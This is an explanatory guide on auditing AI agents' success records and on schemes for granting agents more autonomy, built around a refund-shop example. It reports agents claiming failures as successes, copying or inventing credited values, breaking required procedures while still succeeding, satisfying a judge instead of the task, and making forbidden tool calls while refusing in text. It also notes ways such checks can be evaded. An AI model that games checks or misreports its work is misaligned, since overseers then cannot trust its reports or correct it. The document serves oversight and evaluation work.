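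| Permission a user gave for one task | No; permissions belong in the operator's settings | No |

The agent still has no access to the database of observed outcomes. The checking program copies finished cases into the agent's memory, labeled "paid" or "not paid", but leaves out how each outcome was determined.

These rules exclude most of the agent's work because the shop checks only some of its cases, but the loss may be small. In Xiong and colleagues' health-record test, the agent was 42.9% accurate with a memory of 248 cases selected and pruned using known answers, compared with 31.4% with a memory of 1,881 cases based on its own signal. The 80 confirmed successes from the shop's first sample of 100 could be enough to start.

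The shop should check the largest share of cases just after it launches the agent or gives it a new kind of task, because the memory is small then and each false entry counts for more. If a confirmed success later turns out to be a failure, for example after a complaint, the shop should correct the entry and use the list of source entries in the record to find and rewrite every lesson that drew on it. It should also look at later cases in which the agent retrieved the false entry, since their transcripts may contain the same mistake.

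For training, the shop should keep its original data and add newly confirmed cases in every round, including some that employees handled. It should also set aside confirmed cases that never enter memory or training, and run each new version of the agent on them in a test copy of its systems. If the success rate reported by the judge rises with a new version but the confirmed rate does not, the agent is learning to satisfy the judge, and the shop should go back to the earlier version.

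Some work, such as research proposals, has no grounded outcome to filter by. An operator who trains on a judge's verdicts there can expect some early improvement but cannot directly see when that improvement stops. It is safest to keep such work out of training. An operator who uses it anyway should limit the number of training rounds in advance and have people compare work from the agent's first and last versions without knowing which is which.

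## Auditing a record before relying on it

An auditor who receives an existing track record, for example from a vendor, didn't choose how each outcome was checked and has to work with whatever the record's builders kept. The most useful materials are the transcripts, the agent's saved outputs and the program that graded them. Without these, the auditor can check new cases but can't confirm the old success rate.

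### Four checks on a recorded success

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, describe a procedure for auditing successes that are already on record. It has four checks:

1. Re-run the grader on the saved output. The success has to pass again.
2. Trace the values that earned the credit. The auditor uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to find these values in the output, then looks for their source in the transcript. A value is computed if a command the agent ran produced it, given if it was in the prompt or an input file, typed if the agent wrote it by hand, and ungrounded if it appears nowhere. The success fails if the task required a computation and the agent copied or made up the value instead.
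3. Compare the agent's final claim with the re-graded result. Using the recorded score here would confuse false claims with grading errors.
4. Repeat the task five times with the same settings. All the results have to fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Runs that broke for outside reasons, such as a crashed test environment, don't count.

A recorded success is "trusted" only if it passes all four checks. For a refund, the auditor would repeat the ledger search, find out where the agent got its transaction number, compare its closing message with the ledger, and run the case again in a test copy of the shop's systems.

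In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a task on genetic variants. The grader passed the saved output again, which matched the agent's claim of success. The task required the agent to compute the answer, but the credited answer was in the prompt, and two of the five repeats scored zero. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 priced a set of stock options, all 60 credited values came from commands it had run or files it had read, and all five repeats got full marks.

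Models help with some of the labelling, such as deciding whether a task required the agent to compute a value. Three votes settle each label, and a run counts as gamed only if a majority supports that verdict. Fixed rules then turn the labels into verdicts without changing the recorded score. This limits the influence of a judge misled by confident language and lets anyone see why a success failed the audit.

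The labels can still be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed by hand all 63 verdicts of gaming against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of tasks, and confirmed them all. To test for missed cases, they inserted correct answers into runs that had looked clean. The check flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written. An agent could therefore avoid detection by having a script write an invented number.

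### How many successes survived

Sediqin and colleagues applied the procedure to two sets of tasks, with five models on each. Agents' Last Exam contains long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks and tests the final state of the computer. The table shows how many recorded successes failed each check, and many failed more than one.

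| Check | Agents' Last Exam (84 successes) | Terminal-Bench (180 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the grader | 34 failed, 10 of them because the grader would not run offline | 24 failed, 8 of them because the grader would not run offline |
| Trace the values | 31 failed | 19 failed |
| Compare the claim | 7 failed | 12 failed |
| Repeat five times | 20 failed | 68 failed |
| All four checks | 19 passed (22.6%) | 76 passed (42.2%) |

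No single check could replace the others. Re-running the grader left 50 successes on Agents' Last Exam, and repeating the tasks cut this to 34. Another 15 failed only when the researchers traced the values and compared the claims. Between a third and a half of all flagged tasks failed just one check.

The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the tracing check on 12 of its 18 successes. In a later test, Claude Opus 5.5 gamed only 6 of 97 tasks, but 12 of its 20 successes changed band when it repeated them.

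Comparing an agent's claims with the re-run results adds little to an audit of successes, because a claim of success counts as false only if the re-run has already shown a failure. The comparison is more useful for failures. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 62.7% of its failures as successes, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reported 31.4%. If both models report all their real successes, the newer model's claims are better evidence: a claim of success is 3.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure, compared with 1.6 times for the older model. The share of failures reported as successes also fell from 47.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 25.0% for Opus 5.5, but that difference could be due to chance.

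On Agents' Last Exam, the share of tasks that changed band over five repeats ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, it ranged from 27% to 42%. In a larger set of repeats, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

### Why an untrusted success may still be real

The 77% of successes on Agents' Last Exam that failed the audit were not all shown to be false. Ten failed because nobody could re-run the grader, and without them the trusted share is 19 of 74, or 25.7%. In eight other cases, the check on values reached no verdict, usually because the agent had left no output to trace, and the audit also counted this as a failure.

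A success that the agent can't repeat may still be real. If the refund agent pays a customer on one attempt and would fail on the next four, the customer has the money and the entry is correct. Repeated attempts show how well the record predicts future work, so the auditor should report their results separately from the number of wrong entries. The re-run is the best evidence of wrong entries. It reversed 23 of the 84 successes on Agents' Last Exam (27%) and 16 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench (9%). Each reversal still needs investigation, because the saved output could lack a file that the original grader had.

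Five repeats also give only a rough measure of stability. Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of testing, but on 46% of a 50-task subset in another round with the same settings. The rule also requires only that the repeats agree with each other. One task recorded as a success for Gemini failed in all five repeats and still counted as a trusted success, because five failures are a stable result. An auditor should also require the repeats to match the recorded result, which would reduce the trusted successes from 19 to 18.

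Finally, re-running a faulty grader reproduces its mistakes, so the auditor should test the grader first.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check and sends $60 to a genuine customer. The ledger shows a success, but the same shortcut could later send money to a thief. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a "corrupt success", where the agent reaches the correct end state while breaking the required procedure.

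Three models attempted τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts per task for each model. GPT-5 acted as judge and read the transcripts and the company's policy. It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful attempt that failed any of these six checks was counted as corrupt.

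| Agent | Retail: all successes | Retail: corrupt ones removed | Airline: all successes | Airline: corrupt ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking before the correction and below it afterwards. The errors also varied by model. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action but never called the tool, while Mistral-Large-3 often invented flight details or got refund sums wrong.

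Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own transcripts, so self-preference may have contributed to its low rate.

The range also covers violations of very different severity, since misdescribing a policy counts as much as making a forbidden refund. Such counts depend heavily on the rules, as *Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows. It found that in 128 of 140 transcripts with perfect tau2-bench scores, Claude had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Few shops would distrust a refund because the agent had broken that rule.

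Some violations may also result from faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found faults in 25. In nine of these, the expected actions contradicted the written policy, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

Faulty tasks can also make a record too low. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. But their search began with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

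### Runs that never became entries

Checking every entry won't reveal the runs that somebody left out. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected the code of 50 public projects that train or evaluate AI systems to see how they handle runs that crash, time out or get an unreadable grade. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped some of these runs without a visible count. Others turned them into ordinary scores or recorded them only in a separate log.

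WebArena is a set of web-browsing tasks. Its program skips any task that crashes and averages the scores of those that finish. MT-Bench uses a model to grade chatbots' answers. If its program can't read a grade, it records −1, and a later step removes every −1 before averaging.

The refund agent shows how much this can matter. It succeeds in 800 of its 1,000 cases. Suppose 100 of its 200 failures end with an error message, and outages at the payment processor caused 20 of those 100.

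| What the shop counts | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% |
| Every case except the 20 outages | 980 | 800 | 81.6% |
| Only cases without an error message | 900 | 800 | 88.9% |

The last rule puts the agent above the shop's 88% threshold, even though every remaining entry agrees with the ledger. The auditor has to compare the record with the order system's list of every case the agent received to find the missing ones. Leaving out the outages is defensible if the shop chose that rule in advance and reports how many cases it removed.

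Careless error handling can also make a record too low. In one training toolkit that Masters and colleagues examined, a run scores zero if the scoring program itself crashes.

They also list 37 cases in which different reporting rules can change success rates, costs or running times. Only five compare scores for exactly the same output, so the list shows that rules often differ, but not how large the effect typically is. Their re-grading of saved results provides cleaner evidence. For instance, the pass rate for the same set of data-science competition entries was 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning gold.

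In another case, two agents built on GPT-4o attempted 500 programming problems. One submitted no solution for 50 of them, and the other submitted none for four. The gap between their success rates was 15.6 percentage points when the researchers counted missing solutions as failures and 13.3 points when they left them out.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing each score with a "rollout card" that contains the full record of the runs, the rule that produced the score, and a list of everything the score leaves out. Full records also let an auditor ask new questions. In the published data of one safety test, 4,855 of the agents' written responses counted as safe, but Masters and colleagues found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of these cases. In 997 of those 1,002 cases, the agent had refused the request in its written response.

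### Choosing which transcripts to read

Besides a random sample, the auditor should read some transcripts that look suspicious. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading transcripts from each score band, along with tasks whose results vary between attempts, runs that nearly reached a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. For example, the transcript of a refund that the agent closed without opening the order would be a good one to read.

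In their worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks, and the transcripts showed that it had refused some steps as "too dangerous". A search for typical refusal phrases missed some refusals. The researchers also removed incomplete runs before analysis. That can be reasonable when studying behaviour in finished runs, but an auditor of success rates has to count the incomplete ones first.

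The audit sample should include failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 recorded failures and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 16 of them (10.7%). Two model judges, Codex and Claude, found only about half as many of these errors without the screenshots as with them, so operators should keep such evidence.

Models can narrow down what a person has to read. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty airline tasks, it found 92% of those people had identified, but a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If an agent copies answers almost only in runs that fail anyway, the copying does little to inflate its record.

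### A checklist for the auditor

The auditor should write down the rules for each verdict before looking at the results, then work through these steps:

1. Get a list of all assigned tasks from a system the agent can't edit. Account for each one as a success, a failure, unknown, or excluded for a stated reason.
2. Find out what counted as a success during each part of the period, and whether the definition or the grader changed.
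3. Calculate a separate success rate for self-reported, inferred, model-graded and grounded outcomes.
4. Test the grader on prepared cases, including one in which the agent did nothing.
5. Re-run the grader on a random sample of successes and failures, and compare the results with an independent source such as the ledger. If 60 randomly chosen successes all turn out to be real, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the recorded successes are false.
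6. Trace the evidence behind the credited results, and look for copied or invented values.
7. Count how many confirmed failures the agent reported as successes.
8. Check whether the agent followed the required procedure in confirmed successes, and sort any violations by severity.
9. Repeat some tasks in a test environment, and compare the results with each other and with the record.
10. Report the success rate as a range, together with the number of unknown and excluded cases.

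### Signs of an inflated record

An auditor should be suspicious of a long record with no failures. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would, on average, fail in about ten of 1,000 cases. If the record contains none, the agent may not be reporting its failures, or someone may be leaving them out.

A record of real work with no "unknown" entries is also suspicious, because some outcomes are usually impossible to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a grader that gives credit only when it can cite verified evidence, never on the agent's word. If it can't decide, it withholds credit and marks the evidence as missing. *AgentEval* (2026) uses a third label for undecided runs and reports bounds on the success rate. If a record has no such label, someone may have counted the unclear cases as successes.

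The success rate may also rise when the operator reduces review. Suppose the shop checks all 1,000 refunds one month and records a success rate of 80%. The next month it checks a random 100 and accepts the agent's word for the other 900. The agent works as before and reports success in 89% of its cases. The record then shows 80 confirmed and 801 self-reported successes, or 88.1%, which is enough for promotion. A real improvement or an easier mix of cases could also raise the rate, but then the rate among the 100 checked refunds should rise too.

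## Setting the rule for granting more autonomy

An audited success rate isn't enough to decide whether an agent should get wider permissions. Besides setting its 88% threshold, the refund shop has to decide which cases count, how many to check, and what to keep checking after it widens the agent's permissions.

### Who produces the inputs

Three published schemes set out detailed rules for granting autonomy. AWS scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. Agents in the bottom tier can only read and list records, while those in the top tier have full access with "post-hoc audit only". The top tier starts at 91, but to enter it an agent must hold a score five points higher for the whole 50-action window.

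Accuracy compares results with expected outcomes, but AWS doesn't specify who decides what the outcome of a live task was. That choice could determine whether the refund agent gets full access. Suppose the agent has full marks on the other four measures, worth 75 points. It scores 0.25 × 89 + 75 = 97.25 with the 89% accuracy in its own reports, which puts it in the top tier, but only 95 with its true accuracy of 80%, which keeps it out. Once in the top tier, it could stay there until its accuracy fell below 64%. AWS treats safety separately, so an agent loses permissions immediately if its safety score drops below a set floor, whatever its total.

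Sato published Progressive Trust as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but it is his own proposal, not an IETF standard. It scores five kinds of behaviour from a signed log that the agent can't edit. The one with the largest default weight in the overall score, 30%, is whether the agent's stated confidence matches what happens next. Sato judges this by whether a policy engine, the software that applies the operator's rules, permitted the action. So if the refund agent is 95% sure of a refund, the rules allow it and the bank later rejects it, the agent still earns the best possible mark.

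Another measure is the share of sessions in which the agent achieved its goal. In a companion draft from June 2026, Sato has the enforcement component, which also controls what the agent may do, decide whether the goal was achieved. It compares the final state of the case with a goal state declared at the start, so the agent can't mark its own work as a success. But either the agent or its operator may declare the goal, and the component checks only its own record of the case. If the declared goal is "refund requested", a refund that the bank rejects still counts as a success. The shop should set the goal itself and choose a state that the case can reach only when the money arrives.

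AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* is part of open-source software that controls what agents may change in a computing cluster. At the first of five levels, a new agent only submits proposals, and people grade its diagnoses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. At the next two levels, a person approves each action. At the top two, the software approves any action its safety rules allow. Promotion depends on the agent's accuracy over its last 50 grades and on how many actions it has carried out. In AIP's example, the agent sets the status of each action to "Completed", so the action count relies partly on self-reports.

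The table shows how each scheme would treat a refund that the bank silently rejects.

| Scheme | Input | Who or what produces it | Effect of the rejected refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Accuracy | Not specified for live tasks | Depends on the source |
| AWS | Rejected proposals, which cap the safety score | People who review actions in advance | None, because the bank's decision comes later |
| AWS | Planted cases | A program that compares tool calls with the expected ones | None if the agent made the right calls |
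| Sato | Confidence | The agent and the policy engine | Raises the score if the agent was confident |
| Sato | Goals achieved | The enforcement component | Raises the score if the goal was only to request the refund |
| Sato | Reversed decisions | The enforcement component's log | Helps the score, because nobody reverses a failure they haven't noticed |
| AIP | Accuracy | People who grade the agent's diagnosis | Raises the score if the customer was entitled to the refund |
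| AIP | Actions carried out | Statuses that the agent sets | Raises the count |

A log that nobody can forge and a grade from a human reviewer can both count a failed refund as a success, because neither necessarily shows whether the payment went through. The shop could use any of these schemes, but it would have to supply the outcomes from its ledger.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose the shop checks *n* randomly chosen refunds and finds that all of them succeeded. If the agent's true success rate is *s*, the chance of this result is *s*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time would pass 12 checks in a row about 5% of the time, so 12 successes in 12 checks rule out a rate much below 78% with 95% confidence. In general, with no failures,

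95% lower bound on the success rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

A fourth scheme, gomission.ai's *Trust Graduation Protocol*, requires at least ten human decisions or real outcomes for each type of action and does not count the model's confidence as evidence. The table compares the schemes' minimums with the formula.

| Checks, all successful | 95% lower bound | Where this number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | gomission.ai's minimum; grades for the first promotion in AIP |
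| 12 | 78% | |
| 20 | 86% | Sato's minimum number of sessions; grades for the second promotion in AIP |
| 24 | 88% | Enough for the refund shop's threshold |
| 50 | 94% | Grades before AIP stops requiring human approval |
| 59 | 95% | |
| 299 | 99% | |

These bounds are the best case, because the schemes also promote agents that sometimes fail. AIP stops requiring human approval at 92% accuracy, but if 46 of 50 grades are correct, which is 92%, the lower bound is only 83%. AWS counts actions instead of tasks, so if each refund takes five tool calls, its window of 50 actions covers ten refunds. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles for successive promotions. How much evidence that provides depends on how many tasks the team checks in each cycle.

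The right number of clean checks also depends on what the agent will be allowed to do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires both more test cases and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. A business that wants 99% reliability before the agent may delete customer accounts needs about five times as many clean checks as it would for 95%.

Most good agents fail a test that demands a perfect result from a small sample. Passing any of the four tests in the next table shows, with 95% confidence, that an agent's success rate is above 88%. The table also gives the chance that an agent with a true rate of 95% passes each test.

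| Random checks | Failures allowed | Chance that a 95% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 29% |
| 38 | 1 | 43% |
| 100 | 6 | 77% |
| 200 | 16 | 98% |

The larger tests are no easier to pass for an agent that should fail. Their main benefit is that the shop is less likely to reject a good agent, so they are worth the extra work when a check takes as little effort as a ledger search.

The shop also has to decide in advance which cases make up the test. If it promotes the agent after any 24 successes in a row, an agent with a true success rate of 80% has about a 60% chance of qualifying at some point in 1,000 cases. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using windows that don't overlap for promotion decisions. But each new attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. An agent exactly at the threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing each separate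 test, and up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The shop should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence at each new one.

### Drawing the cases by lot

The formula holds only if every case has the same chance of selection. The shop should draw cases at random from the order system's list after the agent has closed them, so that the agent can't take more care with the ones it expects someone to check.

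Using the agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check would distort the estimate. In the earlier example, the agent reported 890 successes, 90 of them false, and marked 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the false ones. If the shop checked only refunds the agent was sure about, it would draw from the other 790, of which 740 succeeded. It would then estimate a success rate of about 94% for an agent whose true rate is 80%.

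Human reviewers can distort a sample too. In AIP, a new agent's proposals drop out of the count if nobody grades them within a week. If busy reviewers put off the difficult ones, the agent's measured accuracy rises even though its work hasn't changed.

Each type of action needs its own sample. If an agent succeeds on 95% of 900 small refunds and 50% of 100 large ones, its overall rate is 90.5%, which would qualify it for wider permissions on both. Sato advises separate records for agents that work on different kinds of case, and gomission.ai treats drafting an email and sending it as separate actions. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers without supervision but may only draft contract negotiations. AWS, by contrast, gives each agent a single score.

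The refund agent in the running example does only one type of work. The shop picks 100 of the agent's 1,000 cases at random, checks them against the ledger, and finds 80 successes. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 71% to 87%. Even the upper end is below the 88% threshold, so the agent stays in its current tier. The shop would have promoted it based on either its own reports, which showed 89%, or the marks from a judge that favoured its work, which showed 89.5%.

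### Keeping the evidence after a promotion

Promoting an agent usually means less review, so someone other than the agent checks fewer of its outcomes. In AWS's top tier, nobody approves actions in advance, so there are no rejections to limit the safety score. AIP lets people grade actions afterwards, but it uses the last 50 grades however old they are. If people stop grading once the agent works alone, the agent keeps the recorded accuracy that earned its promotion. Its track record then comes to depend on its own inferences at a time when it can do more damage.

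Suppose a later version of the refund agent really succeeds in 95% of cases and earns more autonomy. The shop stops checking the ledger and relies on the agent's reports. A few months later, the agent's success rate falls to 80%. If it still reports 45% of its failures as successes, the recorded rate falls from about 97% to 89%. That is still above the threshold, so the shop sees no reason to act.

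To avoid this, the shop can check a fixed share of cases at random in every tier, and never reduce that share as a reward for good performance. At 1,000 refunds a month, a 5% rate gives 50 ledger checks. If the shop demotes the agent whenever six or more of those checks show a failure, it has a 95% chance of catching the fall to 80% within a month. About once every two years, it would also wrongly demote an agent that still succeeds 95% of the time.

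Some schemes let the checking rate fall over time. *HAIF* suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of the work in the third of its four tiers, then check less as error rates settle. In the top tier, it relies on periodic audits and on monitoring the agent's limits. A lower rate can be reasonable for a busy agent, because the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of checks. An agent with 100 cases a month would need half of them checked to reach 50 checks. The shop should therefore set a minimum number of checks as well as a rate.

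Routine human approval is a poor replacement for these checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites automation research showing that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, and to approve proposals by reflex. Under its scheme, an agent can therefore reach one of the tiers only if the approval log shows that people examine its proposals. Weber and Taneja use the rate at which people correct the agent as their main evidence, but acknowledge that a low rate could mean either a good agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking.

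In Sato's draft, an agent loses marks for asking a reviewer about a trivial decision, and a decision counts as trivial if the reviewer approves it in under 30 seconds. An agent that rightly asks for help would therefore lose marks if the reviewer quickly approved the decision without reading it.

### Lowering a tier on weaker evidence

The shop should raise the agent's tier only on grounded outcomes, but it can lower the tier on an agent's admission, a judge's verdict or a customer's complaint. Wrongly promoting the agent may leave customers unpaid or send money to the wrong people, while wrongly keeping it in a low tier means employees spend time approving refunds they could have skipped. Agents and judges also tend to err in the agent's favour, so their reports of failure are more credible than their reports of success.

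*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that improve themselves using a judge's verdicts. A judge that is occasionally wrong is still useful as an adviser but is a liability if it makes the final decision.

*The Agentic Company OS* sets stricter permissions for raising an agent's trust level than for lowering it. No agent can change the stored levels. A program with fixed rules can lower a level after a severe failure, but only a person can raise one. *HAIF* likewise promotes agents slowly and demotes them quickly, and Weber and Taneja's system automatically demotes an agent when people have to correct it too often.

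Two of the main schemes delay some demotions in ways that seem hard to justify. Sato lets operators automate only the least urgent reductions, so the most urgent ones must wait for a person. AIP's *Trust Gate*, an operator's guide, includes a setting that blocks demotion for a period after each promotion, 24 hours in its example. This protects the agent from demotion when the operator has seen least of how it uses its new permissions. AWS has a better way to stop agents from bouncing between tiers. An agent needs five more points to enter a tier than to stay in it, which makes promotion harder without delaying demotion.

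If the shop demotes the agent quickly, it will sometimes act on a false alarm, such as a complaint invented by a dishonest customer. The shop can limit the damage by making the first response temporary. It pauses unsupervised refunds and checks the disputed case and a few random ones in the ledger. If the warning proves wrong, the agent should get its tier back without repeating the full promotion test.

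### After a change or a long break

A track record describes the agent that produced it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. Last month's ledger checks remain valid after the shop installs a new model, but they may no longer describe how the agent behaves. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory can have the same effect, as can changes outside the agent, such as a new payment processor.

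Shajari therefore doesn't assume that an agent keeps its permissions after a relevant change. His system works out which evidence the change affects and reassesses only the permissions that depended on that evidence. New wording in the refund agent's greeting might affect none of the evidence, while a new model would put almost all of it in doubt.

A moving window of recent results responds much more slowly. AIP gives the example of an agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 82% after a model update. Under AIP's default settings, the agent loses its right to act without approval when its average over the last 50 grades drops below 90%. At 82% accuracy, the average takes about 14 new grades to fall that far. In AIP's example, people give about 52 grades in six months, so the new model could work for around seven weeks with permissions the old one earned.

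AWS tests each new version in a separate environment before release, and one unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release. This can catch a dangerous change, but it isn't designed to detect a drop in success rate from 95% to 85%. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for programming agents, reruns old tasks and automatically demotes the agent if its results get worse. The refund shop could combine these methods. After a model change, it would run the new version on confirmed cases it had set aside, move the agent down a tier, and require a new random sample before promoting it again.

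Demotion also raises the question of what to do with work already under way. AIP lets actions that have started finish under the old permissions. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's permissions and checks the number again just before an action takes effect, so a payment approved before a demotion can't go through afterwards without a new decision. His tests in a simulated trading system show that the mechanism works there, but not that it prevents harm in general.

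Evidence also loses value when an agent is idle. In Sato's draft, each score moves towards a neutral 0.5 if no new results arrive, closing half the gap in 30 to 60 days, depending on the measure. A score of 0.90 for achieving goals would fall to 0.70 after 30 idle days and 0.60 after 60. Each new result resets the idle time, so decay does not discount the old model's results if the agent keeps working after a model change.

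The draft's rules also conflict on low scores. One prevents any score from rising without new evidence, but another lets a score below 0.5 drift back up. An idle agent has given no sign of improvement, so the shop should let old scores fall but not rise. A simpler alternative is to count only checks from the last few months.

Sato requires a person to approve and sign every increase in authority, and operators can't switch this requirement off. AIP promotes agents automatically, but an agent can't exceed the limit an administrator sets for each resource, however good its record is. Human approval is useful because a person may know things that the score leaves out, such as a new refund policy that starts next week. But the person can judge the record only from what the approval request shows. The request should include how many cases the shop checked at random, how many of those had failed,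 and what has changed since, because a single score would hide all three.

### The case against relying on a record

Strict rules are slow to satisfy and can be expensive. Searching a ledger costs almost nothing, but many tasks need a human reviewer. If each review takes 15 minutes, 59 clean checks take about 15 hours. An operator with ten types of action who repeats the test after every monthly model update would spend nearly 150 hours a month on it. Weber and Taneja warn that heavy oversight limits how widely organisations can use agents. Sato adds that cautious operators give new agents narrow permissions, and a good agent may then stay restricted because no one reviews it.

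Rules can also be stricter than their designers intended. One of Weber and Taneja's conditions for promotion is that people corrected the agent less often than they did three windows earlier. An agent that needed no corrections in either window hasn't improved, so it could never advance.

The more serious objection is that a success rate is poor evidence about rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent sends $50,000 to a fraudster once in 1,000 cases and handles the rest perfectly. Its success rate is 99.9%, but it does more financial damage than the current refund agent, whose 200 failed refunds of $60 left customers $12,000 short. A random sample of 59 cases would have a 6% chance of including the fraud. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would take 2,995 checks without a failure.

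*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore argues that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. It predicts that most real applications will stay in the lower three of its five levels. On this view, the shop should first ask who would take responsibility for a wrong $50,000 refund. If nobody would, the agent shouldn't be able to issue refunds of that size, however good its record.

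Supporters of earned autonomy recommend starting each agent with narrow permissions and widening them as evidence accumulates. Most also accept fixed limits. *The Agentic Company OS* always requires human approval for refunds above a set amount, and gomission.ai doesn't allow automatic promotion for payments or external emails. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much a good record should widen an agent's permissions within those limits.

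The refund shop can use both approaches. With a good record, the agent could pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, while larger ones would always go to an employee. The payment processor should enforce that limit, along with a daily total of, say, $5,000. The daily total would cap the loss from a kind of failure that has never appeared in the shop's samples.
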